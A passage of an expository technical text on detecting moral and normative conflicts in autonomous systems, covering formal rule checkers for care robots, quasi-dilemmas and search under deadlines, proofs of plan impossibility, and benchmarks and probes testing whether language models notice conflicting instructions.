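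1. They turn exceptions into conditions. "When the user asks, open the curtains within 30 minutes unless she is underdressed" becomes "when the user asks and is not underdressed, open the curtains within 30 minutes".
2. They write each rule as a formula about times. For every request at a time s when the user is not underdressed, there must be an opening at some time between s and s + 30.
3. They ask the solver for a situation in which the robot has broken no rule so far, but a rule has just started to apply and its response is *blocked*. A duty to act is blocked if the robot has to obey a ban on the same act that lasts at least until the deadline. A ban is blocked if the robot still has to perform the forbidden act before the ban ends.
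4. They add this situation to the rules as a fact and ask for a course of events that obeys everything. There isn't one, and the solver's proof of this identifies the clauses responsible.

Each time limit covers one unbroken period, so in the third step the solver can compare the end of the ban with the duty's deadline rather than check every continuation.

The first step, translating the rules into logic, can introduce errors when a rule has several exceptions. For example, a rule might require a healthcare robot to open the curtains on request, unless the user is undressed, in which case it must refuse and explain why, unless she is highly distressed, in which case it must open them. *Fuzzy Representation of Norms* (2026) points out that earlier formalisations read "unless" as "or", which introduces logical inconsistencies. A checker that used such a translation could report a conflict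 that isn't in the rule. In the SLEEC language, the last exception that holds determines the response, so the robot opens the curtains for a user who is both undressed and highly distressed.

### A repair that leaves a conflict

Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues (2026), in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents*, apply these checks to ALMI, a prototype home robot for people with mild cognitive and physical impairments. Two of its rules are:

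- When the smoke alarm sounds, call emergency support within 2 minutes.
- When someone is on the floor, call emergency support within 4 minutes, unless the person does not assent, in which case do not call for 4 minutes.

Suppose someone falls at minute 0 and refuses help, and the smoke alarm sounds at minute 1. The robot has to call by minute 3 but may not call until after minute 4. If the alarm sounds more than two minutes after the fall, the robot can still call in time once the ban has ended. (Calinescu and colleagues give the ban as four minutes in the rule but three in their explanation.)

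One suggested fix is to shorten the ban to one minute. This works if the fall comes first, because the ban then ends before the call is due. But suppose the alarm sounds at minute 0, and the person falls and refuses at minute 1, before the robot has called. The shortened ban lasts until minute 2, exactly when the time for the call runs out, so the rules still conflict. The robot could have avoided this by calling as soon as the alarm sounded, but its rules allowed it to wait up to two minutes.

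Calinescu and colleagues also describe a filter in the robot's software that lets the smoke alarm override the ban, which would resolve this case. Writing the same exception into the rule would be safer, because the check would then cover it and reviewers could read it. Designers should also rerun the check after every repair.

### What the tools have found

Feng and colleagues tested their program on rules for nine systems, including care robots, a self-driving car, a drone that looks for diseased trees and a hospital triage system. An ethicist, a lawyer, a philosopher, a psychologist, a safety analyst and three engineers wrote 233 rules, between 15 and 39 for each system. The program found 20 situational conflicts and no vacuous ones. Eight were in the rules for a system that monitors whether drivers are paying attention, and three systems had none. The people who wrote the rules judged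 all 20 conflicts to be real. The program analysed each system in less than a minute on an ordinary laptop.

The teams had already reviewed their rules by hand, which probably explains why no vacuous conflicts were left. They missed 20 situational conflicts, which suggests that people find these much harder to spot. All the rule writers co-authored the paper, but none had worked on the program.

Each conflict depended on only two or three of the 20 to 33 facts about the environment that the rules mention. A conflict that depends on two facts can arise whatever the other facts are, and if those two are common, it may arise every day. So it doesn't follow that the rules conflict only in "highly limited environments", as Feng and colleagues conclude.

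Getir Yaman and colleagues built a checker that compares rules two at a time, so it can't find a conflict that arises only when three rules are combined. It also reports each conflict as a bare list of events and clock ticks, which is hard for a lawyer or a nurse to interpret. Kleijwegt, Getir Yaman and Calinescu (2025), in *Tool for Supporting Debugging and Understanding of Normative Requirements Using LLMs*, had a language model explain these lists and suggest repairs. Two small groups of experts each had 25 minutes to correct a set of rules with four planted faults. Both groups corrected all four with the language model, but only two when they worked on a different set without it. This is weak evidence because there were only two groups. A fault also counted as corrected once the checker stopped reporting it, so a group could succeed by deleting a rule that a patient needed.

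### Norms for groups of agents

In multi-agent systems, where many programs or robots share an environment, norms cover whole classes of agents, places and times. *Normative Conflict Resolution in Multi-Agent Systems* (Vasconcelos, Kollingbaum and Norman, 2009) represents each norm as an obligation, permission or prohibition with variables. Suppose robots must clean every room from 1 to 20 and must not clean any room from 15 to 30. The method looks for values of the variables that fall under both norms, which in this case are rooms 15 to 20. The designers can then narrow one of the norms, for example by limiting the ban to rooms 21 to 30.

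Vasconcelos and colleagues also count a clash between a permission and a prohibition as a conflict. Such a clash isn't a moral conflict in the sense used here, because a robot can obey the prohibition by not using the permission.

Norms with deadlines can overlap without conflicting. If a robot must clean room 17 today and must not clean it between noon and one o'clock, both norms apply at noon, but the robot can clean the room in the morning. A detector that checked only for overlaps would wrongly report a conflict. The method of Feng and colleagues avoids this error because it reports a conflict only if the ban lasts until the duty falls due.

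In their survey of this field, Santos and colleagues (2017) distinguish direct conflicts, where the norms concern the same action, from indirect ones, which can be detected only by knowing how different actions, roles or places are related. If a robot must deliver medicine to room 17 but must not enter it, a program that compares only the names of the actions will miss the conflict. Someone has to specify that delivering the medicine involves entering the room.

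### What a clean result proves

SLEEC checkers also need information about which actions an agent can't do at the same time. In the language that Feng and colleagues analyse, a response either requires an event or forbids it, and any number of events can happen at the same moment. Two duties to act therefore never conflict unless a rule forbids one of the actions. A rule to sit with a fallen person and a rule to turn off the cooker in another room would pass the check, although one robot can't be in both places. To find this conflict, designers have to add a rule against doing both at once, or test the robot's possible trajectories in a model of the house.

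The method can also overlook a conflict that arises through a chain of rules. Consider these four:

- After a fall, call the doctor within 5 minutes.
- After a fall, do not call the doctor for 2 minutes.
- When the person reports dizziness, measure her blood pressure within 2 minutes.
- After measuring her blood pressure, do not call the doctor for 5 minutes.

If she falls and reports dizziness at the same moment, the robot can't call in time. It may not call during the first two minutes, and by then it must have taken a measurement, after which it may not call until at least minute 5. The method misses this conflict at the moment of the fall because no ban in force then lasts until minute 5. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that they don't cover such cases, which they call transitive conflicts. Their method would find a conflict just after the measurement, but its diagnosis could then suggest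 calling the doctor before measuring, which the rule about the first two minutes forbids.

A check that finds no conflicts does not cover duties that nobody wrote down. Feng and colleagues found no conflicts among 29 rules for a body sensor network, a set of wearable sensors that monitors a patient's health. Silva Junior, Marsso and colleagues later wrote rules for a similar system, starting from an explicit list of its goals (*Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems*, 2026), and the same checker found a conflict. If a patient restricted her consent while the system was monitoring her outdoors, one rule required the system to stop monitoring and another required it to continue.

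Designers can search for some missing rules by describing outcomes that the rules ought to prevent and using the solver to check whether a robot could obey every rule and still cause one. Feng and colleagues found 38 such gaps in the nine systems, almost twice the number of conflicts. Designers can also describe something that the robot must be able to do and check whether the rules permit it. This is how Calinescu and colleagues found that ALMI could never call for help for an unconscious person, because the person couldn't assent. The rules didn't conflict, since the robot could obey them all by doing nothing. The repair required a new sensor reading to show whether the person was responsive. Both checks depend on somebody thinking of the outcome to describe. *Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems* (2024) notes that what seems obviously reasonable to people is very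 difficult to write down as requirements.

Vague words can hide a conflict too. The solver treats "the person assents" as either true or false, but it can't determine whether a nod counts or whether a confused person can assent at all. If the designers count a nod as assent and the patient's family doesn't, the robot may call for help and report no conflict, even though the family believes it has breached an obligation.

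Even with a complete and consistent set of rules, designers have to check that the robot follows them. Calinescu and colleagues describe a hypothetical design in which the robot ALMI finishes its current task before it responds to an emergency. If someone falls while ALMI is fetching ingredients for a meal, it calls for help after five minutes instead of four. A program found this sequence of events by comparing the design with the rules, which a check of the rules alone could not have done.

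## Searching for a way out before declaring a dilemma

A robot at work may have only seconds to look for a plan that meets all its obligations, while designers checking a set of rules can leave a solver running overnight. If the robot finds no plan, it often can't tell whether none exists or whether it hasn't searched for long enough. *Quasi-Dilemmas for Artificial Moral Agents* (Kasenberg, Sarathy and colleagues, 2018) quotes the philosopher Philippa Foot, who thought that an agent who seems to face a dilemma should often "rack his brains for a way out" and accept the conflict only if he finds none.

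### Quasi-dilemmas

In a *quasi-dilemma*, the agent knows of several courses of action, which may include doing nothing, and each of them breaches some obligation. It doesn't immediately know of a course that breaches none, but one may exist. (The known courses must also breach different obligations, as in an ordinary dilemma.)

In the main example, you are in the cockpit of a train whose brakes have failed, and it is heading for five railway workers. A switch would send the train onto another track, where it would kill one person. The train will reach the junction in about ten seconds. The cockpit may also contain buttons and levers whose effects you don't know.

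An agent might miss a way out because there are too many possible plans to consider in ten seconds, in which case it mostly needs to think. It might also miss one because it lacks information, such as where to find a hidden emergency brake, and then it may have to open a panel or try a lever.

In some cases an agent has to think of another option and then test it. Suppose a military drone can kill a terrorist before he murders twelve people, but its weapon would also hit four civilians. A program that only decides whether to fire has two options, both bad. The drone might be able to draw him away from the civilians, but the program would first have to consider this, and might learn whether it works only by trying.

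Kasenberg and colleagues took the idea from a 2014 blog post, *Virtue Ethics for Robots*, in which Hicks objected that approaches based on principles generally treat the available actions as fixed and known in advance. Hicks distinguished strategic creativity, which finds new approaches to general kinds of situation, from tactical creativity, which uses the particular features of the situation at hand. Designers can exercise strategic creativity before deployment, but only an agent in the situation can exercise tactical creativity.

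### Failing to find a plan and proving that none exists

Checking one plan takes far less work than proving that no plan meets every obligation. Wang and Abdulaziz (2025), in *Formally Verified Certification of Unsolvability of Temporal Planning Problems*, note that such a proof can be exponentially long in the size of the problem. They ran their own program and five other methods on 397 unsolvable problems, with a 30-minute limit per run. The most successful method proved 146 of them impossible, and their own, which checks its proofs with formally verified software, proved 75. Most of the other attempts ran out of time or memory.

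An agent can sometimes prove that a quasi-dilemma has no solution without searching all possible plans. Kasenberg and colleagues are therefore too pessimistic when they write that it can settle the question only by finding a solution or completing that search. In one of Wang and Abdulaziz's test domains, an agent has to mend fuses in a dark cellar by the light of matches, and each match burns long enough for two repairs. The proof that it can't mend seven fuses with three matches uses an *invariant*, a statement that is true at the start and that no action can make false. The invariant here is that the agent has mended at most two fuses for each match it has lit. It is just as easy to show that the care robot can't make three four-minute deliveries in ten minutes, because they would take twelve.

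The difficulty is in finding the invariant. None of the six methods proved more than three of the nine cellar problems impossible.

### Keeping a plan in hand

An agent that spends all its time searching may end up doing nothing. *Learning to Reason in Real-Time* (2026) illustrates this with Frogger, a video game in which a frog has to cross a busy road. The agent moves the frog and the frog survives if the game waits for the agent to finish reasoning, but if the game keeps running, the agent can run out of time before it acts.

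Kasenberg and colleagues therefore want agents to stop searching while they can still carry out the least bad action they have found. An agent could do this as follows:

1. Store the least bad plan it knows, the obligations that plan breaches and the latest time at which it can start.
2. Search for a better plan. If it finds one that it still has time to carry out, store that plan instead, with its own latest start.
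3. If the stored plan breaches nothing, stop searching and carry it out.
4. If the latest start is about to pass, or further search isn't worth the delay, stop searching and carry out the stored plan.

*Learning When to Quit* (2021) explains that an *anytime algorithm* improves its answer over time and can give one whenever someone interrupts it. The search for a way out may be useful even if every plan it finds breaches an obligation, because some breaches are less serious than others.

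An agent can also react and plan at the same time. *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments* (2025) found that running a quick process and a slower planning process in parallel worked better than either alone, although the experiments used only DeepSeek's language models.

### When more search is worth the delay

If an agent only needs to think, Kasenberg and colleagues advise it to keep thinking for as long as it can still carry out its best plan. This is good advice if the plan would work equally well whenever the agent started it, up to the last possible moment. Otherwise, the agent has to compare what it might gain by thinking longer with what it may lose by waiting. *Effort Allocation for Deadline-Aware Task and Motion Planning* (2024) defines the *value of computation* as the improvement in the solution minus the cost of computing it.

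Suppose that throwing the switch now would certainly work and kill one person. You could instead spend four more seconds reading the labels in the cockpit, with a 20% chance of finding an emergency brake that saves everyone. If you don't find it, you throw the switch late, with a 3% chance that it sticks and five people die. The expected number of deaths is:

- 1 if you throw the switch now;
- 0.8 × (0.97 × 1 + 0.03 × 5), or about 0.90, if you search first.

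Searching first is slightly better if the risk that the switch sticks is 3%. If the risk is 10%, searching first gives 0.8 × (0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 5), or 1.12 expected deaths, so throwing the switch at once is better. The two choices are equally good when the risk is 6.25%.

When an agent calculates whether to keep searching, it should look further ahead than the next moment. If it can't learn anything from the labels in under four seconds, and it only considers whether to search for one more second, it will always decide to stop.

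It also requires comparing how bad the breaches are, which isn't necessary for detecting a conflict. The comparison is simple here if one accepts that only the number of deaths matters. For a robot that might have to choose between breaking a confidence and making a late delivery, someone has to decide how much worse one is than the other.

The 20% chance of finding a brake is hard to estimate, and averages from earlier searches can mislead. In *Late but Valuable*, Barazandeh, Lundell and Lugo-Martinez (2026) had a language model decide whether to accept or reject simulated laboratory samples. The system rejected a sample if the model answered late. With a deadline of 2.1 seconds, the late answers would have been worth about five times as much as the punctual ones, because the decisions that took the most thought tended to benefit most from it. Multiplying the share of punctual answers by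 the average value of all answers therefore gave about twice the value that the model delivered.

The same mistake is possible with moral conflicts. Suppose a robot's planner finds a way out in 40% of cases if it has unlimited time, and finishes before the deadline in 50%. The chance of finding a way out in time could be anything from zero, if every successful search is too slow, to 40%, if every successful search finishes in time. Multiplying the two rates to get 20% assumes that success and speed are independent. Designers should therefore record success and timing together for each case.

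### Searching by acting

Sometimes an agent has to act before it has finished planning. *A Formal Metareasoning Model of Concurrent Planning and Execution* (Elboher, Bensoussan and colleagues, 2023) describes a traveller who has to reach an airport terminal within 30 minutes. The train leaves in six minutes and has an 80% chance of getting her there in time, but her planner needs eight minutes to work out the whole journey. If she has to finish planning before she sets off, she can't take the train, and her best option is a taxi plan with a 25% chance of success. If she may set off before her plan is complete, she first spends four minutes planning the taxi journey. This has a 25% chance of producing a plan that works, in which case she takes the taxi. Otherwise she boards the train and continues planning on the way. Her chance of success rises to 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.8, or 85%.

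But boarding the train rules out the taxi, just as the delivery robot's first step towards the western bridge ruled out the eastern one. An agent that needs more time to think should look for a first step that keeps its most promising plans open.

Acting to gain information can do harm or destroy a way out. Suppose an unmarked lever in the cockpit has a 10% chance of stopping the train and a risk *r* of disabling the switch. Otherwise it does nothing, and you can still throw the switch. Pulling the lever leads to 5*r* + (0.9 − *r*) expected deaths, which is less than the one death from throwing the switch immediately only if *r* is below 2.5%. Someone who has never seen the lever can hardly be confident that the risk is that low.

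Kasenberg and colleagues accept that the agent may do best to treat such cases as dilemmas. They add that some exploratory acts, such as shouting and waving at the workers, are so unlikely to hurt anyone that the agent may be obliged to try them.

### Does giving up early guarantee a breach?

Kasenberg and colleagues claim that treating a solvable quasi-dilemma as a dilemma "guarantees that the agent will violate some moral requirements". This is nearly true by definition, because the agent then chooses among the options it knows, all of which violate a requirement. But the agent may be wrong about what those options lead to. In a trolley problem, for example, the person on the other track might step aside, so that throwing the switch would kill nobody.

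A more serious problem is that "solvable" here means only that some course of action would meet every obligation, and the agent may not be able to find it in time. If an emergency brake works only when pulled within two seconds, and finding it takes three, the case is solvable in this sense, but the agent will fail whether or not it searches. If a duty to rescue someone means rescuing her as fast as possible, stopping to think already breaches it.

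The agent doesn't know whether its case is solvable, so the guarantee alone doesn't justify a search. It should search if it has a good enough chance of finding a way out in time and searching does little harm. Kasenberg and colleagues come close to this conclusion when they criticise agents that don't search "when time is sufficient".

### Impossible with which actions?

Sarathy and Scheutz (2017), in *The MacGyver Test*, describe a robot that has to move a block without touching it. A planner that has only the actions reach, grasp, lift, carry and release could prove that the task is impossible, because the robot can't move the block with these actions without touching it. The proof would be correct for those actions, but the robot could also cover the block with a nearby towel and push both along.

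Sarathy and Scheutz call a task a MacGyver problem if the agent can't solve it with what it currently knows but could solve it with abilities it hasn't yet discovered. They show that a program could in principle recognise such problems by searching both the agent's model and the wider world. But this search would take an impractical amount of computation and require a description of the wider world, which the agent lacks.

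Kasenberg and colleagues suggest that quasi-dilemmas might be a subclass of MacGyver problems, but not all of them fit. In some, the solution is already in the agent's model, and the agent overlooked it because there were too many plans to consider. Others have no solution at all.

Language models can suggest actions that a designer left out. In *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?*, Choi, Yang and colleagues (2026) added two options to each of 307 two-option dilemmas: a compromise and an alternative that reframes the problem. People chose one of the added options about 60% of the time. Evaluators generally preferred alternatives written by three language models to those written by people, although the study found a trade-off between structure and practical feasibility in the alternatives.

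These alternatives aren't necessarily solutions. A compromise only had to preserve one core aim from each side, so it could still breach an obligation. An agent that asks a language model for ideas should test each one against all its obligations, preferably without leaving the judgement to another language model. The 15 models that Choi and colleagues tested chose an added option 82% of the time when GPT-5 had written it and 41% when a person had, whereas people chose the two kinds almost equally often. The two groups of options belonged to different dilemmas, so the comparison doesn't prove that the models favoured GPT-5's writing.

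### What the detector should report

If the detector finds a plan that meets every obligation, it should report the plan. Otherwise there are three possible reports:

| Report | What the detector did | Where a way out may still exist |
|---|---|---|
| Proved impossible | proved that no plan in its model meets every obligation | outside the model |
| None found within the limit | searched until it ran out of time or memory | inside or outside the model |
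| Not checked | did not search | inside or outside the model |

The first report establishes a conflict only if the agent could meet each obligation separately. All three reports should list the actions, facts and satisfaction criteria in the model. The second should also give the search limit, the best plan found so far and what that plan breaches.

Wang and Abdulaziz's program reports "unsolvable" only if its checker accepts a proof that no plan exists. But an unverified component turns general descriptions of actions into a list of specific ones. If that component left out an action, the checker could accept the proof even though a plan existed.

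Designers who record "none found" as a conflict will get false alarms, while those who record it as "no conflict" will miss real ones. An agent's willingness to try a plan doesn't show that the plan can work. In *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics*, Miro-Lopez-Feliu, Miró López-Feliu and colleagues (2026) gave four language models planning tasks, some of them impossible. The models recognised this in only 32 of 360 attempts at the impossible tasks, and wrongly called a task impossible in 1 of 1,440 attempts at the others. These were older models without training in long reasoning. Newer models plan much better. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) found that Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 of 360 tasks, compared with 234 for the best conventional planner. But an agent that is good at finding plans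 may still be bad at recognising that there is none. In *Learning the Boundary of Solvability*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2025) report that language models often confuse a problem that has no solution with one that is too hard for them.

A detector can sometimes also prove that its current plan is the least bad one in its model. *Pseudo-Boolean Proof Logging for Optimal Classical Planning* (2025) describes certificates proving that no plan has a cost below a given bound. If costs represent how serious each breach is, and the bound equals the current plan's cost, further search won't find a better plan unless the model changes.

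A proof of impossibility doesn't show people what they could do about it. *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026) discusses *excuses*, which are changes to the problem that would make a plan possible. The care robot with three medicines could report that it would need either two more minutes or a nurse to make one of the deliveries. The nurse may be free, even though the robot's model doesn't include her.

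## Measuring whether a system notices conflicts, and what language models do

To measure how often an agent misses conflicts or raises false alarms, designers need cases in which they already know whether a conflict exists, because the agent's own reports don't show these error rates. Many of the cases must contain no conflict.

### Pairs of cases with known answers

The most useful test cases come in pairs that differ only in whether the agent can meet all its obligations. Suppose a care robot has to stay with a patient who has fallen until a nurse arrives, and also has to bring another patient her medicine by 8:10. The walk takes one minute, so the robot can do both if the nurse arrives at 8:08 but not if she arrives at 8:12. The descriptions are otherwise identical, so a detector that only reacts to words like "fallen" and "medicine" gives the same answer for both and gets one wrong.

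The designers should settle the right answers by checking the possible actions, not by how difficult the cases feel. Here they can list every minute at which the robot could leave. It must leave by 8:09 to deliver on time, but not before the nurse comes. If the nurse comes at the earlier time, the robot can leave at 8:08 or 8:09, but if the nurse comes at the later time, no departure time works. In larger cases, a planner or solver can do the same search. The description must also state what counts as meeting an obligation, because if the medicine were due "this morning", neither version would contain a conflict.

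A later time creates the conflict in this pair, so a detector could score well by reporting a conflict whenever it found a late time. To prevent this, a later time should remove the conflict in half of the pairs. For example, if the nurse arrives at 8:12, moving the deadline for the medicine from 8:10 to 8:20 removes the conflict. The test also needs cases where one duty is impossible by itself, because the medicine is out of stock, and cases where the robot can meet any two of three duties but not all three.

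It helps to score whole pairs as well as single cases. A detector that guesses at random and one that always reports a conflict both get half of the single cases right, but the random one gets only a quarter of the pairs right, and the other gets none.

### Counting both kinds of error

Suppose a robot meets 1,000 cases in ordinary use, and 40 of them are real conflicts:

| | Detector reports a conflict | Detector reports none | Total |
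|---|---|---|---|
| Real conflict | 36 | 4 | 40 |
| No conflict | 48 | 912 | 960 |

The detector finds 36 of the 40 conflicts (90%) and raises a false alarm in 48 of the other 960 cases (5%). Only 36 of its 84 alarms are correct (43%), so a nurse who responds to every alarm will find that most are false, even though the false-alarm rate seems low.

Overall accuracy is an especially poor measure here. This detector is right in 948 of the 1,000 cases, or 94.8%, while a detector that never reported a conflict would be right in 96%.

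The share of alarms that are correct depends on how common conflicts are. If a fraction *p* of cases are conflicts, and the detector finds a fraction *r* of them and has a false-alarm rate *f*, the share of correct alarms is *rp* / (*rp* + *f*(1 − *p*)). With *p* = 0.04, this gives the 43% above. On a test set where half the cases are conflicts, 95% of the same detector's alarms would be correct, so a designer who quoted that figure to a hospital would greatly overstate how reliable the alarms would be there.

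Equal numbers are still a good choice for the test. Forty conflicts are too few for a precise estimate, since a detector that finds 36 of them could plausibly have a true detection rate from 77% to 96%. Designers can measure the two error rates on a large balanced set, estimate how common conflicts are from a sample of ordinary use, and then calculate the share of alarms that are correct.

Many studies combine the two measures in an *F1 score*, the harmonic mean of the share of conflicts found and the share of alarms that are correct. The detector in the table has an F1 of 58%. On a balanced set, a program that always reports a conflict has an F1 of 67%, so a score near that level is no evidence that a detector can tell conflicts from non-conflicts.

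### Three questions about a language model

Engineers can look up whether a rule-based robot added "not (wait and rescue)" to its background facts. A *language model*, a program that has learned from large amounts of text to produce more of it, usually has no such record, so they have to test three things separately:

- *Representation:* can someone work out from the model's internal activity whether the obligations conflict?
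- *Report:* does the model mention the conflict, either when someone asks or without being prompted?
- *Action:* does the model do something different because the obligations conflict?

The answers to these three questions can differ. A model may correctly say, when asked, that two instructions conflict, yet carry out one of them without comment when nobody asks. Or it may ask for clarification whenever a request is long, which can be mistaken for noticing a conflict. Matched pairs help with all three questions, because anything the model does in both versions can't be a response to the conflict.

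### Benchmarks that announce the dilemma

Most tests of moral reasoning in language models present a conflict that has already been identified, so they don't measure whether the model would notice it. *D2VBench* (Hao, Cao and colleagues, 2026) collects 10,000 everyday scenarios in Chinese. In one, a pesticide dealer's products have polluted the rivers and poisoned villagers. The government will ban the products within three months, but his father regards any change as a betrayal of the family, and other dealers threaten a boycott. The scenario ends with the question "how should I decide?"

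The model answers in its own words, and two other models match the answer to one or more of four possible actions. For each matched action, they count how many of about 13 points the answer covers, under headings such as consequences, risks and responsibility. Hao and colleagues generated the scenarios to contain "obvious value dilemmas". A model can't overlook a dilemma that the user has just described, and false alarms can't be counted because there are no conflict-free scenarios. The benchmark measures which action a model recommends and how fully it justifies that action.

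Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, also start from ready-made dilemmas. They use MoReBench, an earlier collection of cases for which professional philosophers listed the points a good analysis should cover. When three leading models analysed the cases in their own words, they scored between 68% and 72% against these lists. Zhu and Lazar instead asked the models to write the lists themselves, as the philosophers had. The models' lists captured 84% to 89% of the philosophers' points. Four much smaller models scored between 53% and 58% on their analyses, while their lists captured 81% to 86% of the points.

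This is encouraging for one part of the problem, because an agent has to identify its obligations before it can check whether they conflict. But Zhu and Lazar divide moral reasoning into finding the relevant facts, turning them into moral considerations, weighing those considerations and recommending an action. Their division doesn't include checking whether the agent could satisfy all the considerations. A model could name every consideration in the nurse example and still not work out that 8:12 is too late.

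The small models' scores also suggest that the task is easy to do well on. A model with three billion parameters (the numbers that a model adjusts in training) came within seven percentage points of GPT-5.4. On 100 of the cases, points that only the models listed outnumbered points that only the philosophers listed by more than two to one. Zhu and Lazar count this in the models' favour, but it could be a drawback in a conflict detector, because each consideration wrongly treated as an obligation could cause a false alarm.

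### Noticing conflicting instructions

He, Zhang and colleagues (2025) come much closer to testing detection in *ConInstruct*, although their conflicts are between writing instructions rather than moral duties. They began with 100 requests for emails, stories, travel plans and similar texts, each with several requirements. GPT-4o proposed further requirements that contradicted the existing ones, and human annotators corrected its proposals. For example, one request asks for an email of exactly five sentences and later for at least ten. The final dataset has 100 requests without a conflict and 864 with exactly one.

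They asked 18 models whether each request contained conflicting requirements, and published an F1 score for each of nine types of conflict. All nine scores depend on the same 100 conflict-free requests, which makes it possible to calculate from the scores how many conflicts each model found and how many false alarms it raised. The first two columns of figures below come from that calculation, which assumes each model gave a single yes or no for every request.

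| Detector | Conflicts found | False-alarm rate | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 92% | 8% | 91.5% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 99% | 26% | 87.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86% | 9% | 86.6% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 99% | 91% | 67.1% |
| A program that always answers "yes" | 100% | 100% | 65.6% |

The two Claude models have almost the same F1 but make opposite mistakes. Claude 4.5 Sonnet missed hardly any conflicts but reported one in a quarter of the conflict-free requests. Claude 3.5 Sonnet raised far fewer false alarms but found only 47 of the 100 conflicts between a required keyword and a required phrase. Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 67%, barely better than a program that always answers "yes". Its score looks like a modest success only because He and colleagues compare the models with random guessing, which scores 49%.

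If 4% of requests in ordinary use contained a conflict, as in the 1,000-case example, only about one in seven of Claude 4.5 Sonnet's alarms would be correct.

The two versions of each request aren't perfectly matched, because the one with the conflict always has an extra requirement at the end. A model could therefore do better than chance by looking for that requirement, without noticing the conflict. Adding a compatible requirement to the other version would have prevented this. The annotators also revised any conflict they found ambiguous, such as "150–200 words" against "must be brief". This was sensible because the right answer has to be certain, but it leaves out conflicts that depend on what counts as meeting a requirement. Such conflicts are common among moral duties, where terms like "promptly" and "with proper care" are no more exact than "brief".

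### Reporting a conflict that nobody asked about

He and colleagues also gave six models the conflicting requests without asking about conflicts. When a request contained one or two, GPT-4o simply wrote the text 97.5% of the time, meeting some of the requirements and not mentioning the rest. Claude 4.5 Sonnet did best, and even it mentioned the conflict in only 45% of cases. In 36% it asked the user what to do, and in 9% it chose an interpretation and explained its choice. (GPT-4o classified the answers, and agreed with human labels on 98% of the 400 that He and colleagues checked.)

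This silence was partly a failure to report conflicts that a model could detect. When asked, Qwen2.5-32B found nearly every conflict in requests that contained more than two, but it rarely mentioned them unasked. Claude 3.5 Sonnet mentioned a conflict in 32% of requests with one or two conflicts and in 64% of those with five or six, so a model may be more likely to pass over a single serious conflict than several small ones.

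An obvious remedy is to tell the model to look for conflicts and ask the user whenever it finds one. He et al. tried this with four models. The table compares the results with those from the plain yes-or-no question. The yes-or-no figures are again calculated from the F1 scores.

| Model | Found, yes-or-no question | False alarms, yes-or-no question | Found, told to ask the user | False alarms, told to ask the user |
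|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85% | 13% | 96% | 40% |
| GPT-4o mini | 93% | 28% | 96% | 53% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86% | 9% | 82% | 28% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 86% | 14% | 84% | 22% |

With the instruction, the models rarely passed over a conflict without mentioning it. Without it, GPT-4o had asked about only 1% of the conflicts. But all four models raised many more false alarms than when they were asked the plain question, and the Claude models also found slightly fewer conflicts. The two prompts were worded differently, so the comparison isn't exact, but it suggests that designers should try asking about conflicts in a separate step before the model starts the task. All these models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better.

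The models' actions also changed when requirements conflicted, but not in a way that suggests they had noticed the conflict. He and colleagues put the new requirement before the original one in some requests and after it in others, and the models were more likely to follow whichever came later. A model that gives extra weight to recent text would do the same without detecting a conflict. A care robot that can fulfil only one of its duties to two patients shouldn't choose based on which patient the nurse mentioned last.

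### Reading a conflict from internal activity

A model that doesn't mention a conflict might still represent it. Researchers look for such information with a *linear probe*, a simple classifier that takes the numbers a model computes while reading a text, multiplies each by a weight, and adds them up. If the total reliably separates two kinds of text, the model's internal activity contains information about the difference. Researchers can also treat the weights as an arrow, or *direction*, in the space of the model's activity and compare the directions of different probes.

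In *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) trained probes for six kinds of moral concern, including care, fairness and authority. He then used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to write 300 short dilemmas, 20 for each of the 15 pairs of concerns. In one dilemma between care and authority, a nurse gives a dying patient an unapproved painkiller because following the protocol would mean hours more agony. For each pair, he trained another probe to separate its dilemmas from morally neutral sentences.

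If a model represents a dilemma between care and authority partly as a mixture of the two, the direction for the dilemma should lie partly in the plane that contains the directions for care and authority. Reblitz-Richardson measured the squared length of the part of the direction that lies in that plane, as a share of the whole. This share can range from 0 to 1:

- For a dilemma's own two concerns, the average was 0.118.
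- For pairs of concerns that had nothing to do with the dilemma, it was 0.044.
- For random directions, it was about 0.001.

The dilemma directions overlapped with their own components about 2.7 times as much as with mismatched ones. The two concerns contributed almost equally. The overlap ratio in a larger model was 2.8.

He concludes that the model "represents moral tension itself, not a pre-resolved judgment". The experiment doesn't establish this, because the probes never had to distinguish a conflict from a case in which someone could satisfy both concerns. If the protocol had allowed the painkiller, the sentence would still be about a nurse, a dying patient, pain and rules, and a probe that responded to those topics would classify it as a dilemma. One would also expect equal contributions from care and authority in a text that mentions both.

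The other 88% of each direction is also inconclusive. Reblitz-Richardson sometimes attributes it to features specific to conflict, such as tension and trade-offs, but elsewhere suggests that much of it reflects style, because the dilemmas are brief stories while the single-concern sentences are plain statements. His data can't distinguish between these explanations. The dilemma probes were right 94% of the time, but each probe's accuracy is the best result from 16 layers, measured on about four test examples.

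Even if a probe did separate conflicts from matched cases, it would show only that the model contains the information, not that the model uses it. Researchers can test whether the model uses it by removing or strengthening a direction and checking whether the model's answers change. Reblitz-Richardson did this for the single concerns but did not compare the effect with that of changing a random direction, and he treats the results as preliminary. All his models were base models, which have not been trained to follow instructions.

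A better experiment would use pairs such as "the doctor who can approve the painkiller will arrive in two minutes" and "in two hours". Researchers could train the probe on hospital cases and then test it on promises, rescues and deliveries. If the probe still worked, it would probably be detecting the conflict rather than the topic.

### Dilemmas that a solver has checked

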